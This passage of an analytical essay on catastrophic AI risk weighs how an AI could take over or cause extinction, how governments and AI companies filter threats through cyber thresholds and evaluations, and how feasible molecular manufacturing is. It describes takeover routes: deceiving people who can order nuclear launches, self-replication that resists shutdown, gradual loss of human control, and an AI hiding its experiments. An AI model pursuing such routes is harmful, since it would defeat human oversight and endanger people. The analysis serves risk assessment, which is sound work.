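Vermeer writes that the attempt would fail if the AI lacked any of these four capabilities. He thinks causing extinction would be immensely difficult but not impossible, and he finds it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review of possible causes, concludes that nobody can rule out human extinction, though it may seem unlikely.

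RAND also concludes that none of its scenarios could happen by accident. Critch and Krueger's argument that an AI could kill people as a side effect doesn't contradict this, because it concerns an AI that could already remake the planet. An AI limited to existing technology would have to work hard to reach every survivor, and it is hard to see why it would unless it aimed to cause extinction.

Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development over a highly uncertain danger, because people greatly value AI's likely benefits. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, tighter limits on the most potent greenhouse gases and better surveillance for pandemics. These measures would also help against human attackers, so they make sense even to someone who doubts that an AI would try to kill people.

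### Taking control without killing everyone

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) objects that RAND tested the wrong outcome, because conquerors rarely have to kill everyone. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the population. By contrast, leaving only a few thousand people alive today would mean killing more than 99.9999% of humanity.

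The Dutch comparison makes conquest look too easy. It leaves out the soldiers who died in the fighting. The Dutch also surrendered to an army that had already invaded, and an AI would first need something equivalent to that army. The occupation ended after five years because other countries kept fighting, whereas an existential catastrophe has to be permanent.

The objection is nevertheless strong, because it removes two of RAND's four requirements. An AI that ruled people would not have to want extinction, and it would not need to run without human maintainers, because it could keep them alive and working. A reply in the comments adds that, once people had permanently lost control, an AI would have billions of years to cause extinction if it chose to. It could use that time to build machines that would let it do without people.

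The Observatory's other main complaint is that RAND gives no reason why a future AI would limit itself to three kinds of attack. It argues that RAND's researchers were in effect trying to predict the plans of something much smarter than themselves. The results can't show that methods RAND didn't examine would fail, particularly if an AI could invent new ones.

But other people can't check a critic's claim if the critic names no method. RAND's hypothesis has the advantage that a single convincing scenario would refute it, and a commenter on the Observatory's post asks why the post doesn't offer one. The Observatory suggests that an AI might manipulate the media or steal money and hire people, but it admits that these ideas are speculative and that calculations would do little to prove or disprove them. Critics have good reasons not to publish detailed plans for killing everyone, so the lack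 of a public example is weak evidence that none exists. Without one, though, outsiders have to judge the claim mostly by how plausible it sounds.

RAND also analysed each method separately, although it acknowledges that a capable attacker might combine several. If one disaster killed 99.9% of eight billion people, eight million would survive, and a second that killed 99.9% of the survivors would leave only 8,000. In practice, the second disaster would probably kill a smaller share, because survivors of the first would tend to be isolated or well protected. However, RAND points out that a small remaining population would be more vulnerable to a later natural catastrophe.

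The Observatory does praise RAND for focusing on what AI could do, since a sufficiently capable AI would be dangerous whether it had bad goals or bad owners. It also notes that RAND considers two nuclear dangers serious, though RAND doesn't expect either to cause extinction. An AI could deceive the people who can order a launch, or it could gain unauthorised control of nuclear systems.

### Present means as a lower bound

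An argument that relies only on existing technology is easier to test than one about machines that have not been built, because researchers can count warheads and measure how well an AI persuades people or breaks into computers. If an AI could defeat humanity with existing technology, that would be enough to make the case for serious risk. If it could not, it might still be able to with new technology.

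Suppose *p* is the chance that an AI could defeat humanity with present means, and *q* is the chance that new technology would let it win if present means were not enough. The total chance that it could win is then

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*.

If *p* were 10% and *q* were 20%, the total risk would be 28%, and an estimate that counted only existing technology would leave out almost two-thirds of it. These numbers are only illustrative. New technology could also reduce *p*, for example through faster vaccines or more secure computers.

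The size of *q* depends heavily on takeoff speed. If AI produced a century of technological progress in ten years, an analysis based on the technology of 2025 could be badly out of date within two or three years. At the pace of recent decades, it would remain fairly reliable for much longer. RAND's findings are therefore more useful for judging near-term AI than for judging a superintelligence that has had years to build laboratories and factories.

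Leaving out new technology also makes it harder to explain how an AI would win. Yudkowsky and Soares can say that its weapons would be centuries ahead. Someone who relies on existing technology has to explain how an AI would overcome humanity's material advantage when people can also cut the power to its data centres. Superior strategy and good coordination between copies would help, but nobody knows whether they would be enough.

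An AI in that position would have good reason to avoid open conflict and make itself useful, as Carlsmith's chimpanzees do. The danger would then depend largely on how much of the economy and the armed forces people had handed over to AI, and on whether people could still run them without it.

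## How official bodies and AI companies separate near-term from long-term threats

An official who accepts that AI could do great harm still has to decide which threats to prepare for now. CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer from a Washington think tank, warns that confusion over how to define and rank severe AI hazards could make it harder for policymakers to tell them apart. In practice, governments and AI companies rely on some mix of four filters:

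- a time horizon, which limits the analysis to what could happen within a set number of years
- evidence from present systems, such as experiments or recorded incidents
- a named pathway, meaning a described chain of events that leads from AI to the harm
- a measurable threshold, meaning a test result that would show that a model had become dangerous

The table shows roughly what each filter does to the five levels of the capability ladder.

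| Filter | Present technology | Same technology at larger scale | Unbuilt technology | Planets and stars | Unknown physics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30-year horizon | Keeps | Keeps | Depends on takeoff speed | Probably drops | Drops |
| Evidence from present systems | Keeps | Mostly drops | Drops | Drops | Drops |
| Named pathway | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps a few examples | Mostly drops | Drops |
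| Measurable threshold | Keeps | Drops | Drops | Drops | Drops |

At the recent pace of research, a 30-year horizon would probably exclude general molecular manufacturing. But if AI made research ten times faster, those 30 years would bring 300 years' worth of progress. An analyst who excludes molecular machines because of the horizon is therefore assuming a fairly slow AI takeoff.

Requiring present evidence rules out most of the industrial explosion scenario, because nobody has ever run an economy without workers. Requiring a named pathway would keep that scenario, since *AI 2027* describes one in detail, but would rule out Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a superintelligence would find something as powerful as nanotechnology, as well as any vague story about takeover by persuasion.

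Thresholds exclude the most threats because a test examines a single model. An industrial explosion would depend on a whole economy, so no company can test for one before it releases a product.

### A 30-year assessment for the US government

In 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires an assessment of catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. The Department of Homeland Security asked a research centre run by RAND to prepare it. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers six hazards: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024) points out that the Act defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction. Under that definition, a permanent AI takeover that left people alive would count only as a global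 catastrophe.

Willis and colleagues treat AI differently from the other five hazards because it has "no inherent kinetic or physical effect". An asteroid does damage by hitting the Earth, whereas AI makes other dangers worse, "like pouring gas on a fire". Even without superintelligence, it could do so by helping malicious people or by failing in critical systems that people had entrusted to it. Their description is fair for software on its own, but it would fit less well if AI ran factories and vehicles.

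They are more dismissive of AI takeover. They call its likelihood over a century unknowable and say there is "no compelling evidence" that it could happen within 30 years. They also ask what a highly capable AI would have to do to cause a catastrophe. Two members of the team, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, later tried to answer this question in RAND's 2025 extinction study.

The 30-year claim has weak support. Its footnote cites an article about AI consciousness and a paper on whether sudden jumps in language models' abilities are a mirage. Neither is about robots, weapons or industry. The assessment also acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling of AI risk in either direction, so the lack of evidence for takeover is not very reassuring.

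A comparison with supervolcanoes shows how much the quality of evidence matters to the authors. They put the yearly chance of a supereruption at about 0.0067%, which implies a chance over 30 years of

1 − (1 − 0.000067)^30 ≈ 0.2%.

In one study, 80 participants, 32 of them with expertise in AI, gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. Taken at face value, that makes AI about 25 times as likely as a volcano to cause a catastrophe. But the volcano estimate is based on geological evidence and the AI estimate on opinions, which is a good reason not to rank the two risks by these numbers alone.

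The assessment lists warnings and large-scale evacuations for supervolcanoes, but marks response and recovery as "not applicable" for AI because the pathways and outcomes are too uncertain. That uncertainty is a weak reason not to prepare, since some preparations would help after many kinds of disaster. For example, the assessment recommends stockpiling food and medical supplies against nuclear war, and those would be just as useful if an AI had caused the emergency.

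### The International AI Safety Report

The nations at the 2023 AI summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned a series of reports on the science of AI safety. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) led more than 100 experts in writing the latest, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February. Twenty-nine nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated an adviser. The report summarises current scientific evidence, so it relies heavily on what researchers have observed in present systems.

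According to the security association ASIS International, the report classes "hypothesized loss of control" as a malfunction, along with made-up facts and faulty computer code. It defines loss of control as at least one AI system operating beyond anyone's control. This grouping makes sense if the cause is a system doing something its makers did not intend. But it does little to separate risks by scale, even though a false answer and a permanent takeover need very different responses.

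According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the report found that general-purpose models still failed at simple tasks, such as counting objects or reasoning about physical space. This finding describes the models available when the experts wrote and does not show how far such systems can advance. It still matters to anyone who expects an AI to run machinery soon, because Binder's argument assumes that AGI would have those skills.

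According to the policy institute IISD, the report recommends managing risk through threat modelling, capability evaluations and incident reporting. Threat modelling corresponds closely to the pathway filter, capability evaluations to the threshold filter, and incident reporting to the present-evidence filter. Incident reports can only cover dangers that have already begun to appear. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists assessing loss-of-control risk as a research priority separate from testing systems.

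### What the companies track

The leading AI companies publish frameworks that state which abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest to writing the filters down. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five conditions:

- Someone can identify a causal pathway to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the capability.
- The harm could be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
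- Nobody could have caused the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- People would feel the harm immediately, or have no feasible way to remedy it.

Three areas meet these conditions: biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, and AI that improves AI. OpenAI keeps a second list of abilities that need more study, including "autonomous replication and adaptation", in which an AI survives, copies itself, resists shutdown and acquires resources.

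Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for AI that helps people make known chemical or biological weapons, AI that helps them develop new ones, and misaligned AI that could carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings. Another threshold covers automated research in fields where fast progress could upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. Of these fields, Anthropic currently evaluates only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess.

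Google DeepMind's framework also covers biological and cyber threats and automated AI research. A September 2025 update (Google DeepMind, 2025) expanded its treatment of models that might interfere with people's ability to direct or shut them down, and added harmful manipulation. OpenAI instead handles persuasion outside its framework, through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

None of the three has a working test for robotics, manufacturing or self-sufficient AI. The closest is OpenAI's most severe biological threshold. A model would meet it if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it could make a biological threat from start to finish without human help. This threshold covers an AI that controls physical equipment, but only in one kind of laboratory. Autonomous replication is a much lower bar than self-sufficiency, because an AI that earned money and rented servers might meet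 it while still relying on people to make its chips and electricity.

Legislators who start from the companies' lists may repeat these omissions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that company frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

### One threshold, from definition to release

OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber attacks has already affected a product. A model meets the threshold if it can find and develop exploits for unknown security flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets, given only a broad goal. Under its framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

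On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. It paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests that followed. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke into both. OpenAI declared on September 1 that Astra met the Critical threshold.

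OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, added monitoring that can stop the model mid-task, and at first limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It had also paused some training for two weeks after a separate incident in which AI agents running a cyber test broke into another company's systems. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's broad release, as GPT-6 Astra, on September 3.

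The release came only 27 days after the first announcement. The threshold clearly changed what OpenAI did, and the company published its reasons. But OpenAI wrote the definition, ran the tests and decided that its own safeguards were enough. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on other layers of protection to catch the roughly one attempt in 12 that got past the model itself.

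An outside evaluation also found rapid progress with some limits. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, found that success on hard challenges rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with Astra. Neither model solved any of the challenges that Irregular classes as "Elite".

### From forecast to measurement in a year

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimates the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by February 2026 the institute had cut its estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, doubling every eight months gives a 2.8-fold increase, while doubling every 4.7 months gives nearly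 a sixfold increase.

The AI Security Institute also builds simulated company networks for models to attack. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended one. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps.

In December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on the hardest network the institute had built, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) notes that the institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

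The result does not show that a member of the public could use the model to break into a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Even so, the change has been fast. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the fastest took just over five hours and about $50 of computing.

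The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the institute's view that cyber skill increasingly emerges as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If other dangerous abilities appear the same way, an institution can't wait for a company to announce that it is working on them.

Few physical abilities will be as easy to measure as the ability to attack a computer network. The institute can reset a simulated network and let a model attack it again within hours, but a realistic test of whether AI could run a chip factory would require access to a real one.

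### Mirror life

Policymakers sometimes respond to a danger before anyone can measure it. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in left-handed and right-handed versions, but life uses almost entirely one version of each. A mirror organism would use the opposite versions, and nobody can build one yet. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could be extraordinarily dangerous because immune systems and natural predators might fail to stop them.

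The scientists published a technical report of about 300 pages with their warning, which let others assess the danger. They divided the problem into questions that specialists could check separately, such as how far researchers were from building a mirror cell, how immune systems would respond and whether countermeasures would work. No mirror organism existed, but they could draw on experiments with mirror molecules. They estimated that building a mirror organism would take at least a decade, and said they would change their minds if there were compelling evidence that mirror life would be safe.

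They also recommended that researchers not create mirror organisms unless such evidence appears and that funders refuse to pay for the attempt, but said that work on mirror molecules for medicine could continue. In 2025 a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror organisms.

Mirror life had a named pathway and a rough time horizon, but nobody could test a present system for it. In similar cases, officials could therefore accept a careful technical argument when direct evidence is impossible. The same kind of analysis could help with molecular manufacturing, since specialists could examine the particular designs people have described.

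The mirror life precedent is less helpful for technologies that only a superintelligence might think of. Mirror life is a recognisable line of research that scientists can stop pursuing and funders can refuse to support. A moratorium would also do little to restrain an AI that ignored it.

### Risks without an owner

Officials and companies have good reasons to keep tested threats apart from speculative ones. A company can set a threshold for cyber attacks, find that it was badly designed and fix it. Outsiders can check whether the company did what it promised. Because the AI Security Institute had measured the same thing repeatedly, it could tell within months that its forecast had been too slow. If officials gave equal attention to every scenario that physics might allow, they would have less time for dangers they could reduce this year.

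But a danger that builds slowly may never cross a threshold. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats gradual loss of control as a separate risk from sudden loss of control. Suppose companies and armies handed more work to AI each year until people could no longer manage without it. Every model along the way might pass its tests. The process would also probably not meet OpenAI's last condition, since the harm would not be immediate and people could reverse it for a long time. Detecting it would require monitoring the economy rather than the models. For example, a statistical agency could publish the doubling time of robot production at little cost.

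If AI changes very fast, tests may come too late. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) sets out three views of where AI is heading, and breaks risk down into threat, vulnerability and consequence. Governments can reduce vulnerability before they know which view is right or how fast AI will change, for instance by keeping power stations able to run without AI.

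AI research connects the two lists. Companies can measure it today because it happens mostly inside computers, and it could also make the other dangers arrive sooner. An AI that greatly sped up its own improvement might soon speed up robotics and weapons research too. Anthropic gives this as a reason for its threshold, saying that AI research alone could make its other listed threats, "and more", develop very quickly.

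A model meets Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automated research. If better algorithms and more computing power normally gave a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the rate would give two years' gains in one, or 81-fold (9 × 9).

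This proved hard to judge from tests. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was increasingly difficult to confidently rule out an earlier version of the threshold, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. On November 10, the company declared that it had met the current version. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as saying it based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In documentation dated a day earlier, the company had said that its newest released model probably did not meet the threshold.

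Anthropic thus applied a rule based on a forecast, where most institutions would require measurements. That makes the decision harder for outsiders to check, but waiting for a model that clearly qualified could leave very little time to act. On November 30, the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

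## Whether molecular machines could be built, and with how much experiment

People have described molecular manufacturing in more detail than any other technology that nobody has built, so it is a good test of how much anyone can say about the third level of the capability ladder. Chemists and engineers have argued about it for forty years, mostly without experiments to settle anything, though they have had some since late 2025.

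### Drexler's proposal

Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide at random until some react. In 1986, Drexler proposed using tiny machines to hold reactive molecules and press them together at chosen spots. This approach is called positional assembly, and chemistry driven by mechanical force is called mechanosynthesis. His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) gave detailed designs for gears, bearings, conveyors and robot arms that would be made of stiff, diamond-like solids and run in a vacuum.

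The parts have to be stiff because heat makes everything shake. If an arm resists sideways pushes with stiffness *k*, its tip wanders by a typical distance of

√(*k*_B*T* / *k*)

where *T* is the temperature and *k*_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre wanders by about 0.02 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the distance between neighbouring atoms in diamond. An arm a hundred times softer would wander by 0.2 nanometres and often hit the wrong atom.

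Small machines can also work very fast. If the tip of an arm moves at one metre per second, an arm one metre long makes about one stroke a second, and an arm a million times shorter makes about a million. Drexler's example in *Engines of Creation* was an assembler of a billion atoms that places a million atoms a second. It would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Ten hours would allow 36 doublings, enough to turn one assembler into 69 billion.

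These figures assume plenty of raw material and power, and no time lost to inspection or repair. They also assume that the machine already exists. Drexler's method, exploratory engineering, uses known physics to work out what a finished machine could do, but not how to make the first one.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering the hollow carbon molecules called fullerenes. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that a machine could control a reaction only by controlling every atom near the reaction site. This would take several manipulators, which, being made of atoms themselves, would be too thick to fit. He also argued that an atom that bonded to a manipulator might not come off.

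Drexler and several colleagues answered that nobody had proposed fingers that grip single atoms. A tool would carry one small fragment, already bonded to its tip, to the right place. Ribosomes position molecules for reaction without controlling every atom nearby.

Drexler and Smalley argued again in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Smalley accepted that something like a ribosome could do precise chemistry, but pointed out that ribosomes need water, and that biology can't make steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler replied that his machines would use neither enzymes nor water. They would only control where molecules met, and the molecules would then react as they ordinarily do. Smalley thought pushing two molecules together would mostly give the wrong product.

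Drexler's argument about fat fingers was stronger than Smalley's. The sticky-fingers problem is harder because no general argument can solve it. A tool has to hold a fragment tightly enough to carry it but release it once it touches the surface, and whether the tool can do both depends on which atoms are involved. Neither Drexler nor Smalley could point to an experiment in which anyone had built up a stiff structure this way.

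Congress had meanwhile asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. In its 2006 review, the council did not call it impossible. It concluded that theorists could calculate the performance of such systems but could not reliably predict which reactions they could carry out, or their error rates, speed and energy efficiency. Nor could anyone predict how complex the products might be, or which line of research would lead to such systems. The council recommended funding experiments to test the models. These unknowns include most of what a risk analyst would want to know, so the review gives little support to confident forecasts in either direction.

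### Why the work on diamond stalled

People have moved single atoms for decades. A scanning tunnelling microscope holds a sharp needle just above a surface and measures the current that flows between them. In 1989 researchers at IBM used one to drag xenon atoms across nickel and spell the company's name. But xenon barely sticks to nickel, while building a solid object requires breaking and making strong chemical bonds. In 2003 a team in Japan broke and re-formed such bonds in silicon, using mechanical force alone to pull single atoms out of a surface and put them back.

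In 2023 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, looked into what had happened to the plan to do the same with diamond. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two theorists who followed Drexler, had started a collaboration in the early 2000s to build a "nanofactory". They hoped to assemble complex structures in parallel by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, every publication the collaboration listed was theoretical or computational.

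One of those papers gives an example of sticky fingers. It simulated a tool that places a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The pair bonded to the surface readily, but when the tool pulled away, taking the carbon with it required less energy than leaving it behind. The transfer failed in four simulations out of five with a germanium-based tip, and in all of them with a silicon-based tip. A later paper reported that a more advanced simulation of the germanium tool succeeded every time, which titotal found surprising. The tools also tended to bond to one another, which would be a problem in a factory that used many of them.

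Only one experimental group joined the project. It was led by Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, who had earlier criticised the idea. The group spent ten months on diamond and got a few blurry images. Moriarty told titotal that the trouble was largely practical. On silicon, a researcher can restore a damaged microscope tip by pushing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the researcher has to move the tip to a metal sample for repair and then back. Clean, flat diamond surfaces are also hard to prepare. The group had much more success after moving to silicon, where its results included a switch that worked by mechanically tilting pairs of atoms.

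This is good evidence about how such projects fail. The calculations may have been sound, but the people doing the work couldn't use them because they couldn't see the surface they were working on. The failure is weaker evidence that the technology can't work, since the effort was tiny. In 2023, titotal guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the pace of research then, if they ever came.

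Some public funding followed. A slide deck from the U.S. Department of Energy (2019) describes a mechanosynthesis project at the University of California, Los Angeles, as one of five projects the department was funding on atomically precise manufacturing.

### Carbon on silicon, 2025–2026

The field has moved faster since then. The new results come from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company supported by the Canadian government, and Freitas and Merkle are among the authors. The company's main advance was to swap the roles of the microscope's needle and the surface below it. Normally the needle is the tool, but chemistry with it is unreliable because nobody knows exactly how the atoms at its end are arranged. In the company's version, the needle is a silicon tip whose flat end is the workpiece. The surface below is dotted with identical tall molecules, each of which can both image the workpiece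 and react with it.

In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) used this method to pull single hydrogen atoms off silicon by motion alone, succeeding in 27 of 28 attempts.

Five months later the company was adding atoms as well. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*. They first cleared two hydrogen atoms from a chosen spot, then pressed a tool molecule carrying two carbon atoms against it. When they pulled the tool back, the carbon usually stayed behind. They made an X from nine such pairs. By adding a second pair on top of a first, they also made a chain of four carbon atoms, a structure nobody had reported before. In their most complicated sequence, they built two of these chains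 side by side.

| Step in the sequence | Successes | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Place one carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% |

If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all four right is about 70%. Even at 97% a step, a sequence of a hundred steps would succeed only about one time in 20. An operator placing one atom at a time would need an error rate below one in a billion to have an even chance of building Drexler's billion-atom assembler with no mistakes. A machine could tolerate some faults, and an operator could correct others, but an error rate of 3% a step is still very far from one in a billion.

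A companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), reports removing atoms. On bare silicon, the same tool left its carbon behind only 54% of the time and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The researchers then replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon so that the tool would grip its fragment more tightly. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 trials. They used it to carve an L shape by removing about ten atoms, and they could also remove a silicon atom that ended up in the wrong place.

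In 2023 Moriarty could still say that nobody had assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with a scanning probe. That is no longer quite true, because the four-carbon chains are a small step beyond flat structures. But the chains sit on silicon and are not diamond, and nothing built this way so far moves or makes anything. The carbon work ran at 4 degrees above absolute zero, each tool molecule delivers only one fragment, and the operators stop to take an image after every small approach.

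Better automation could speed up the slow parts of this work. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory has developed an AI system that manipulates individual molecules to build materials. But Ventura's generally enthusiastic survey, *Engines of Creation at 40* (2026), still calls the nanofactory a long-term goal.

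### Starting from biology

Many people who take molecular manufacturing seriously now expect it to start with proteins and DNA, which already assemble themselves with atomic precision. In one such route, sketched by Drexler, proteins would form the first crude machines, which would then help build stiffer ones.

This route has produced more results so far. Researchers can fold DNA into boxes, spheres and flasks, and one team used a DNA device against tumours in mice. A British group built a molecular arm, driven by changes in acidity, that picks up a molecule, swings it across and sets it down. Others have modified natural ribosomes to accept building blocks that living things don't use. Chemists have also made a small artificial molecule that links amino acids in a set order, though each link takes hours, while a ribosome makes several every second.

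None of this can yet make the hard, dry materials in Drexler's designs. Proteins and DNA are floppy, and most of them work in water, where parts drift into place and every step succeeds only with some probability. Ben Snodin, who studied the field as a researcher at Rethink Priorities, noted in 2022 that nobody had used a protein structure to hold molecules in position for assembly, perhaps the first step on Drexler's route. titotal doubts that a soft biological machine would help much with the later steps, since a computer-controlled microscope already holds a tool more steadily than a protein could.

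Companies will pay for the route's early products as medicines and materials, whereas few people have a commercial reason to put a dozen carbon atoms on silicon. This demand may make the route more likely to produce something useful, but it may also mean that the route never produces diamond gears.

### Could a superintelligence skip the experiments?

Most people in this debate agree that a civilisation with unlimited time could build something impressive. titotal is more than 95% confident that self-copying machines more impressive than bacteria are possible in some material. The disagreement is over how much trial and error a superintelligence would need. Yudkowsky has argued since at least 2008 that it might design working protein machines largely by thought, then use them to build better ones.

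One argument against this is the amount of computation it would take, because the equations of quantum mechanics can be solved exactly only for small systems. Even describing 300 particles that can each be in two states takes 2^300 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Chemists therefore use approximations. The time needed for the most popular, density functional theory, grows with roughly the cube of the number of atoms, so going from a hundred atoms to a million multiplies the work by about a trillion. With the more accurate methods that chemists use as a benchmark, doubling the number of atoms can multiply the work by more than a hundred.

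An engineer who runs a company trying to build Drexler's machines made this case in an online debate. He added that density functional theory ignores the weak attraction between neighbouring molecules, which matters greatly in machines with sliding parts. That overstates the problem, since chemists routinely add a correction for this force, as Cowie and colleagues did.

The usual reply is that an AI could pick designs whose behaviour is easy to calculate and leave wide margins for error, so it would not have to predict everything. Programs that predict how proteins fold already do well without solving the quantum equations.

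Those programs, however, learned from more than a hundred thousand experimentally measured protein structures. Nobody has comparable data for diamond-like machinery, which is the other main argument against skipping experiments. Many different models will fit the few existing results but give different predictions for a new machine. Some of the published results are also wrong, and an AI that ran no tests would struggle to tell which. The engineer compares the task to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind his back, which ten thousand geniuses could not work out even if they thought about it for a billion years.

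That comparison is unfair to the AI, because no law of nature fixes the number of fingers, while chemistry follows from known laws. In principle, enough calculation could replace the missing data. In practice, the two arguments support each other, because an AI that worked entirely by thought would have neither good data to make up for rough calculations nor exact calculations to make up for poor data.

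One participant in the debate gave the ten thousand geniuses a 40% chance of designing working nanotechnology in their billion years, with at most 10^30 computing operations and no useful experiments. The engineer answered with a flat no, and pointed out that 10^30 operations would take the world's largest supercomputer about 30,000 years. Neither could offer much evidence, because nobody has designed a complicated machine in an unfamiliar material and had it work the first time.

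The experiments from Ottawa provide a little evidence about how much experiment would be needed. Cowie and colleagues calculated the strength of the two bonds that compete when the tool pulls away. The bond holding the carbon to the tool was 5.200 electronvolts, and the bond holding it to the silicon was 5.139. By these figures, the silicon bond should break first and the carbon should leave with the tool, but in more than 90% of trials the carbon stayed on the silicon. The difference between the two figures is smaller than the typical error of such calculations, so the calculation could not reliably predict which bond would break.

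But a fuller simulation of the whole movement did predict that the carbon would stay. Blue and colleagues also changed one atom in their tool because they calculated that the bond would be stronger, and the new version worked every time. In 2026, theory is a good guide to what to try next, but experiments are still needed, even for a reaction that moves two atoms. A superintelligence would have better theory, though nobody knows how much better, and a design with thousands of different reactions would require thousands of predictions, any of which could be wrong.

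One reader put a less extreme case to titotal, in which a million superintelligences could run experiments with a cooperative country doing the lab work. The reader guessed there was a 50% chance of a very powerful nanofactory within a few years, but only a 5% chance that it would be made of diamond-like material. titotal thought experiments would still be the bottleneck, particularly for an AI that had to hide. It could hire human laboratories, which work at human speed, or get people to build it an automated one, which would probably take several years. The reader thought people following an AI's instructions would work much faster than people do now, and that an automated laboratory might take less than a year to build.

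The amount of experiment needed matters to the risk of AI takeover because a machine designed purely by thought might appear without warning. On present evidence, some programme of experiments looks necessary. It would require specialised microscopes, custom chemicals and skilled staff, and few laboratories in the world have all of these. Other people would therefore have a chance to notice the work, at least while people still ran the laboratories.

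### Estimates of timing

Snodin's 2022 estimates are among the few that break the question into parts. They cover "advanced nanotechnology", which includes Drexler's version and anything else that could make a wide range of high-performance products as cheaply and quickly. Snodin put the chance that this is possible between 20% and 70%. The median guess for its arrival, if it is possible, was about 2110, though Snodin called all these numbers "very made up".

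The chance of seeing it by 2040 without transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, was 1–2%. The chance of its arriving by 2040 after such AI was

0.16 × 0.5 × 0.4 ≈ 3%,

where the factors are the chance of transformative AI by 2040, the chance that the technology is feasible, and the chance that AI would then deliver it in time.

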